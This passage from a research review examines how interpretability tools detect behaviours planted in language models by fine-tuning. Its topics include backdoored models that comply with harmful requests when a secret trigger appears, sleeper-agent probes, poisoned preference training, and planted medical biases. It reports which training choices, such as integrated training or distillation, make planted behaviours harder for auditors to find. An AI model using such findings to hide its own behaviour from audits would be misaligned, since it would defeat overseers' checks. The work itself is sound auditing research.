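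Training settings unrelated to the content also mattered. Higher learning rates led to more intruder dimensions. With α = 2r, intruder dimensions disappeared from the Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics at r = 2,048, but with α fixed at 8, they appeared at every rank. So the same data can add a strong new direction or modify existing ones. The toy model's density and importance don't capture this difference, because both runs can use the same examples and the same loss.

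*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports a seemingly different result. In its measurements, the strongest singular vectors before and after fine-tuning were nearly orthogonal, while the weaker ones changed little. But it compares only vectors with the same place in the ranking. If the two strongest vectors swap places, each is orthogonal to the vector it is compared with, even though neither has changed. Shuttleworth and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each new vector with all the old ones.

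An intruder dimension is not a dedicated dimension in the toy model's sense. Before fine-tuning, the singular vectors of a square matrix with 4,096 rows already form a complete set of axes, so the squared cosines of any direction with them add up to 1, and no direction can be orthogonal to them all. A direction can have a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one, but then it's a mixture of all 4,096. Singular vectors are also always orthogonal to one another, so they can't simply be the feature directions of a network whose features overlap heavily.

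The effects on ordinary text suggest that intruder dimensions interfere with natural features. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix and left the other weights unchanged. In the Llama model trained on mathematics with r = 256, scaling it by 0.3 lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1 per cent and reversed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning. When they instead shrank original singular vectors of about the same strength, forgetting increased.

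Shrinking the intruder directions improved the model's performance on text outside the new task, so they were also active there, either as a constant shift or because they responded to natural features. The experiment also shows that these directions were larger than the task required. LoRA may therefore make a planted property easy to find because it is large rather than because it has low overlap.

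However, a readable trace does not seem to require intruder dimensions. Minder and colleagues planted three false beliefs in three models using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, they could decode relevant tokens from the average activation without subtracting the original model's activation. They didn't count the intruder dimensions in these models, but if full fine-tuning rarely produces any, as in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, the trace must have another source.

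### Directions that respond to a trigger

Some directions in the weight difference behave like features that vary with the input. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied models with a backdoor, which normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They decomposed the changes to two weight matrices in every layer and kept the 20 directions that each change writes to most strongly. For each direction, they recorded the range of its cosine similarity with the model's activations on ordinary conversations. They flagged a new text if any token's similarity to any direction fell outside that direction's range.

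In nine setups, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, this method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the texts with a trigger the first time they appeared. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary test questions. An equal shift on all texts couldn't have produced this result, because it would already be part of the normal range.

In 2024, Anthropic built linear probes for sleeper agents, using the difference in activations between contrasting sentences as the probe direction. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes, with their own sentence pairs, for a model whose backdoor came from poisoned reinforcement learning. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests but didn't perfectly distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it. One direction from the weight difference, the twelfth strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated the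 two kinds of prompt whether or not the request was harmful. So a probe built from a plausible contrast can detect something other than the planted feature, even when that feature is clearly readable along a single direction.

The alarms are better evidence of low interference than an average shift is. The normal range comes from trigger-free texts in which many natural features are active, so a trigger stands out only if its effect is larger than the interference on those texts. But a long vector would stand out as much as one with little overlap, and Zhong and Raghunathan did not test whether rare natural features stand out as clearly along directions of their own. An alarm can also come from any of 40 directions per layer, so it doesn't show that the backdoor occupies a single dimension.

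A backdoor also does not always dominate the matrix that contains it. When the researchers tried their method without the original model, by decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. In the second group, the backdoor was among the strongest changes but apparently not among the strongest directions of the finished network.

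### What changes when the average shift is removed

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for activation changes that vary with the input. Chopra fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. In the three layers examined, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher.

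That number understates the change, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of their length. Chopra passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the values of its entries. In layer 22, the similarity of these values fell to 0.56 after training on logical inference. But an entry switches on only above a threshold, so a moderate disturbance in any direction can switch many entries on or off. The drop is therefore hard to interpret without a random disturbance of the same size for comparison. The autoencoder also describes every change in terms of the original model's features, so it can't show whether fine-tuning added a new one.

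Chopra then subtracted the average change, which removes any constant shift, and decomposed the rest. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the remaining variation, depending on the task. So fine-tuning can produce a change that varies with the input and lies mostly along one line. In layer 22, the variation was more spread out, and the most prominent direction Chopra singled out accounted for 17 to 33 per cent of it.

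Chopra also moved the original model's activations along such directions by a typical amount and recorded which dictionary entries switched on or off. Some were for subjects unrelated to the task, and this happened with all kinds of training. If the new changes were orthogonal to the natural features, moving along them should not have changed those features' readings. This is some evidence of overlap, although an autoencoder can respond to a movement that is orthogonal to a feature's own direction. Gemma also presumably already had some skill at the four tasks, so fine-tuning could reuse more of the network than it could for an unusual planted behaviour.

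## Do planted behaviours stay easy to find when they are trained more realistically?

If planted behaviours are easy to find because they are dense in the training data, diluting them should make them harder to find. The mixing experiment of Minder and colleagues was consistent with this, but the planted beliefs weakened along with the trace. To separate the two effects, researchers need models that show the same behaviour equally often after different kinds of training. Sheshadri and colleagues had already varied the training in AuditBench, and some of their variants were easier to read than others. However, Szablewski and colleagues point out that the AuditBench comparison did not control for how strongly each variant showed its behaviour.

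### Three behaviours, seven kinds of training

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in two language models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The first is a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F. The second is a preference for Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third is a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

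Two of the training methods use demonstrations and synthetic documents, as in AuditBench. A third is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two answers counts. In a pair about the army whose answers differ only in a mention of submarines, the loss rewards submarines but not military vocabulary in general. Training on demonstrations rewards both.

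The researchers used each of these three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six variants. In the seventh, called integrated training, they repeated OLMo's original preference training with the behaviour written into less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 examples, which was possible because OLMo's developers published its training data. This approximates how a behaviour might arise from ordinary training data that happen to favour it. Gemma's data are not public, so they added the same stage to the finished model.

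They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the variants showed each behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts. On test prompts, nearly all variants were within six percentage points of the integrated one.

| Behaviour | Rate in the original models | Rate in the organisms |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3% | 23–34% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
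| Mentions of submarines | 15–21% | 72–81% |

On unrelated prompts, the organisms showed their behaviour in only 0.14 per cent of answers on average. The main comparison leaves out the submarine models trained on documents, because the OLMo versions already revealed the behaviour in their ordinary answers. The whole suite has 61 organisms, including repeated runs, and another 96 models that learned a behaviour from another model's answers.

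### Four ways to read a model

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to activations from an earlier layer, or to an activation difference, to see which tokens they make more likely. Szablewski and colleagues took the 100 most likely tokens and added up the probabilities of those related to the behaviour. The Jacobian lens works similarly but first corrects for the average effect of the layers between the earlier layer and the output.

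An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. Here it described activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviours. Another language model, with no other information about the behaviour, read the descriptions and guessed what the training had changed. The score is the share of correct guesses. The fourth method was steering with averaged activation differences, as in the study by Minder and colleagues, and it also ended with a guess.

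To measure how high scores can get by chance, the researchers applied the judge for one behaviour to organisms with another. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes should show no sign of submarines, so anything the submarine judge finds there is noise. This noise floor was at most 6.4 per cent for activation oracles, but many logit-lens scores fell below the logit lens's own noise floor.

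All four methods test whether someone can recover the behaviour from the activations, not how much the planted directions overlap with others.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

For the submarine behaviour in OLMo, the logit-lens scores differed by a factor of 20 between training methods. The table gives the best of three layers:

| Training | Share of examples with the behaviour | Behaviour rate | Logit-lens score |
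|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 100% | 75% | 0.69 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 50% | 77% | 0.16 |
| Preference pairs only | 100% | 75% | 0.21 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 50% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Integrated preference training | 1.8% | 81% | 0.03 |

The scores fall as the behaviour makes up a smaller share of the training data, as the density account predicts, but they do not track the number of relevant examples. The integrated model was trained on about 7,000 submarine examples, about 19 times as many as the model trained only on preference pairs, yet its score was one-sixth as high. However, integrated training also used a quarter of the learning rate and started from an earlier version of the model, so dilution may not be the only cause.

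The other two behaviours do not follow this order. For the false facts about cakes, only the models trained on documents had logit-lens scores above 0.01, and mixing in unrelated data barely changed them (0.024 without, 0.021 with). For Italian food, the integrated model had the highest score of all, but at the middle layer, where nearly all the study's logit-lens readings were at or below the noise floor.

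Activation oracles and steering give more consistent evidence about integrated training. With both methods, the integrated variant scored essentially lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour in both base models. The oracles led to the right guess in 10.8 per cent of cases for integrated variants, compared with 41.1 per cent across all directly trained variants.

The ranking of the other methods changed from one behaviour to another, and sometimes with the base model. It also changed when the researchers trained submarine models on newly generated examples instead of adapted versions of existing ones. The new models were generally harder to read at similar behaviour rates, although the shares of relevant data in the post-hoc recipes were the same. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested shuffling only on the cake behaviour. Its scores were already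 low, so the test may underestimate the variation for more readable behaviours.

### How much should dilution matter?

The two-feature example from earlier gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In that example, a planted feature needs an importance above 2/p − 1 to get its own dimension. The threshold is 1 for a feature that is always active, 3 for one active half the time, and about 110 for one active in 1.8 per cent of examples. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data should therefore matter much less than integrating the behaviour into a large, varied data set.

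The activation-oracle results roughly fit this prediction. Integrated variants were consistently hard to read, while one-to-one mixing had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo variants, mixing clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Mixed variants tended to score lower on the logit lens where it gave usable readings.

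Density alone does not explain the two cases in which mixing raised accuracy, but mixed and unmixed models also differed in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues usually had to train the mixed models for longer to keep the behaviour equally strong. Their mixed preference-trained cake model was trained on about 6,750 examples about cakes, and its unmixed counterpart on 2,688. For Italian food, the mixed document-trained model was trained on more than twice as many relevant documents as the unmixed one, at twice the learning rate. This additional training could have restored a trace that dilution had weakened. Much of the unrelated data also consisted of duplicates, which reduced its variety.

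Minder and colleagues had the opposite problem. They kept the number of relevant documents fixed, but the behaviour weakened as they added other documents. Neither study varied density while holding both the training and the behaviour constant, which may be impossible if a diluted behaviour takes longer to learn.

A constant shift would also become weaker with dilution. By the earlier formula, the best shift shrinks to half its length with one-to-one mixing and to less than a fiftieth in the integrated submarine data. The formula assumes that the unrelated examples penalise the shift. This is less certain in preference training, because a constant push towards submarines makes both answers to a gardening question slightly less likely, and these changes largely cancel in the loss. In any case, the main readings did not concentrate on prompts that trigger the behaviour, so we can't use them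 to tell a weaker constant shift from a feature that has lost its dedicated dimension.

### Learning a behaviour from another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Szablewski and colleagues used each organism as a teacher and the other base model as its student, because hidden signals in the answers might have transferred traits to a student with the same base model as its teacher. They again matched the behaviour rates.

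| Models | Correct guesses from activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained variants | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Density may explain part of the drop. The researchers did not filter the teachers' answers, so the students' data included many answers without the behaviour. A teacher with the Italian preference shows it in only about one in eight answers to the test questions about food, and its student presumably learned from a similar proportion. A constant shift is less useful to a student that must also learn from answers on the same topic without the behaviour.

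But density can't explain the fivefold difference between students of preference-trained teachers and students of teachers trained on demonstrations. Both kinds of teacher showed the behaviour about equally often, so its density in their students' data should have been similar. The answers must have differed in some other way, such as style. The researchers suggest that the artificial style of the original training data makes ordinary organisms easier to read, and that students avoid much of this style because their teachers express the behaviour in otherwise ordinary answers. If so, teachers trained on demonstrations may pass on more of the artificial style than preference-trained ones.

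Distillation does not always hide a behaviour, however. Some teachers had no special training and showed the behaviour only because a prompt told them to, and their students were comparatively easy to read. These teachers also showed the behaviour in up to 12.5 per cent of unrelated answers, and some of their students did the same to a lesser degree. This could explain why the students were easier to read.

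Mixing lowered the oracles' accuracy by 17 points for students of teachers trained on demonstrations, raised it by 10 points for students of teachers trained on documents, and hardly changed it for the other students.

### Damage to the model

Planting a behaviour can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers should check for such damage before drawing conclusions from a model organism. Besides the planted behaviour, they measure general knowledge with the multiple-choice test MMLU and the quality of chat answers with MT-Bench. They test how well a language model can distinguish the organism's written reasoning on school mathematics from the original model's. They also use the method of Minder and colleagues to decode the average difference between the two models' activations on unrelated web texts into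 tokens, and count how many relate to the fine-tuning.

They applied these checks to 19 of the OLMo organisms in the suite by Szablewski and colleagues. Organisms that showed their planted behaviour equally often could differ greatly in general quality. On MT-Bench, the original model scored 5.3 out of 10, the cake model trained on mixed demonstrations scored 3.9, and the cake models trained on preferences scored at least 5.0.

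Using the logit lens on each organism's own activations, Wang and colleagues found that organisms closer to the original model were easier to read, even though training had presumably changed them less. Within each behaviour, the logit lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with MT-Bench. Organisms with more natural-looking reasoning also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.58.

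These correlations rest on only 19 models, and the 95 per cent interval for MT-Bench runs from 0.13 to 0.85. They disappeared when the logit lens was applied to activation differences, and activation oracles showed no clear relationship in either version. The readings were also tiny. In the original measurements of the OLMo suite, tokens related to the behaviour had a total probability below 0.001 whenever the logit lens was used without a reference model.

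The training method seems to account for most of the relationship between general scores and logit-lens scores. Preference-trained models had better general scores and higher logit-lens scores than models trained on demonstrations or documents. Preference training may produce activations that are easier to decode with the logit lens, whether or not the model is damaged.

Pando, another suite released in 2026, allows a larger comparison. Each of its models follows a hidden rule when it recommends for or against buying a car, such as "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". Wang and colleagues took 80 of these models, which had been trained on yes-or-no answers, and trained a new version of each from the same base model, using preference pairs and the same rule. A language model could identify the original models' reasoning in about 77 per cent of cases, but the new versions' reasoning in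 only about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers then tested whether agents could work out the rules with nine tools. Rule recovery with the logit lens improved most in the organisms that had regained the most general ability. Changes in the four quality measures explained 25 per cent of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the rule's complexity explained. This comparison holds the rule constant, so it is stronger evidence than the correlations in the OLMo suite. Most of the other tools showed no such relationship.

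Among the original models, those with better general scores had rules that were easier to recover, whatever tool the agent used. The same was true for an agent that saw only ten of the organism's decisions and nothing of its internal workings, because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when planted. The correlation vanished once the researchers accounted for this, so a simpler analysis would have been misleading. Comparisons between planted behaviours in other suites could have the same flaw, because a complicated behaviour may be harder to find however the network stores it.

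Adding unrelated data is supposed to make a planted behaviour less prominent, but it can also damage the model. In the OLMo suite, adding unrelated chat data to the cake and Italian-food demonstrations lowered MT-Bench scores. If the behaviour then becomes harder to read, this damage is a serious alternative to the density account, which attributes the difficulty to more interference.

### Removing the constant shift

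Wang and colleagues' token test on unrelated web texts is the most direct check for a constant shift in these experiments. In 14 of the 19 OLMo organisms, at most 0.5 per cent of the decoded tokens related to the planted behaviour, although all 19 showed their behaviour at least three times as often as the original model. Narrow training therefore does not always leave the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found. The other five were:

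| Organism | Relevant tokens, unmixed | Relevant tokens, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, preference pairs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Submarines, demonstrations | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Mixing almost eliminated the trace in three cases, as one would expect of a constant shift. It did not do so for the cake documents, even though Minder and colleagues had greatly weakened the trace of similar documents with the same mixing ratio. The length of training may explain the difference, since the mixed model here was trained on only about 720 documents about cakes, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. A model may first learn to add the same vector to every text and only later learn when to leave it out.

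Another way to discourage a constant shift is to include examples on the same topic where the behaviour would be wrong. Wang and colleagues did this when they planted three biases in medical versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model is biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third towards low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they used 1,500 cases with the relevant patient group and 500 with other patients, for whom the answer had to be medically correct.

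A constant preference for low doses would fail on those 500 cases, so the model has to respond to the patient's group. The researchers found that such cases help a model learn to show the bias only for the relevant patients, but they did not report how the cases affect the decoded tokens. In the organisms trained without chat data, an average of about 1 per cent or fewer of the decoded tokens related to the bias. This shows that a strong conditional behaviour can leave almost no readable shift on unrelated text.

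Mixing in chat data couldn't improve much on this, and it led the organisms to copy the style of the added conversations. Bullet lists appeared in 11 per cent of their written reasoning, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original model. For all three biases, chat data made the reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. A tool that compares two models could pick up these differences in style even though they are unrelated to the planted behaviour.

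Preference training again preserved more of the original model than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on general medical questions, measured as a share of the original model's, was 10 to 17 percentage points higher. The researchers suspected that preference training helps because it ties the model to its starting point, but adding an explicit penalty for moving away from that point to supervised fine-tuning did not have the same benefit. Without an added loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer, however, many organisms trained on preferences either failed to learn the bias or produced unusable text, because the loss then only compares the two answers and may let both become improbable.

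The researchers got their most natural organisms by merging a preference-trained model back towards the original one. If W₀ are the original weights and W₁ those after training, the merged weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 0.8, the model with the age bias showed it as often as before, while its medical accuracy and written reasoning moved closer to the original model's. The bias fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower.

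If activations respond roughly linearly to a small change in the weights, merging shortens the planted vector without changing its direction. In the earlier example of a feature of length 3, multiplying the length by 0.8 reduces the signal from 13.4 to 10.7 standard deviations of the interference, while the summed squared overlap stays at 10. So merging mainly tests the effect of the vector's length. The bias survived merging, which suggests that training had made the change larger than the behaviour needed, much like the LoRA directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues could shrink with almost no loss of accuracy. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure the length of the planted vectors or their overlap with others.

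### Results that depend on the reading tool

The medical organisms also show how much the content of a behaviour matters. All three biases had the same proportion of relevant training cases, so density in the training data can't explain why an auditing agent that could only talk to the models found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. One reason is that the models revealed some biases in their reasoning more often than others. When they chose the biased answer, they cited the patient's race in 79 per cent of cases, sex in 44 per cent and age in 9 per cent.

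Organisms that kept more of the original model's abilities were not consistently easier or harder to read either. With the Jacobian lens, organisms with the race bias showed more relevant tokens the better they answered general medical questions (rank correlation 0.49). Organisms with the gender bias showed fewer relevant tokens the better they chatted (−0.40), and the age bias gave a similar result (−0.49).

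Auditors don't always use relevant readings. Sheshadri and colleagues called this the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, and Wang and colleagues give an example involving the age bias. Steering made one model mention lithium when the patient was taking a different drug. The auditor pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age, although auditors without the steered answers had recognised the preference for aggressive treatment.

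In the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, the apparent effect of training depended on whether the tool had a reference model. The accuracy of activation oracles varied greatly with the training method when they were given the difference in activations between an Italian-food organism and an earlier version of the model, but it was roughly the same for every method when they were given the organism's activations alone. Steering also worked best at different layers for different behaviours, revealing the Italian preference best from the middle layer and the submarine behaviour best from later ones. If the training methods differed mainly in how much the planted feature overlaps with others, the tools would probably agree more.

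Sparse autoencoders found hardly any sign of the planted behaviours on general prompts. The researchers tested 12 Gemma organisms with an autoencoder trained on the original model and counted active dictionary entries whose labels related to the behaviour. Only one organism exceeded the noise floor, and only barely (6.2 against 5.7 per cent). This result may be poor evidence about planted features, since a dictionary from the original model has no entry for a direction that training added later.

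On prompts about military subjects, however, all five submarine organisms exceeded the noise floor for entries related to submarines. This was the only test in the suite that examined the models' internals on prompts that trigger the behaviour, and an auditor would have to know the subject in advance to repeat it. Even the original model exceeded the noise floor when the researchers examined it alone. The entries that became more active were also the original model's own, so training in these organisms seems to have at least partly strengthened an existing representation of submarines, which would require no new dimension.
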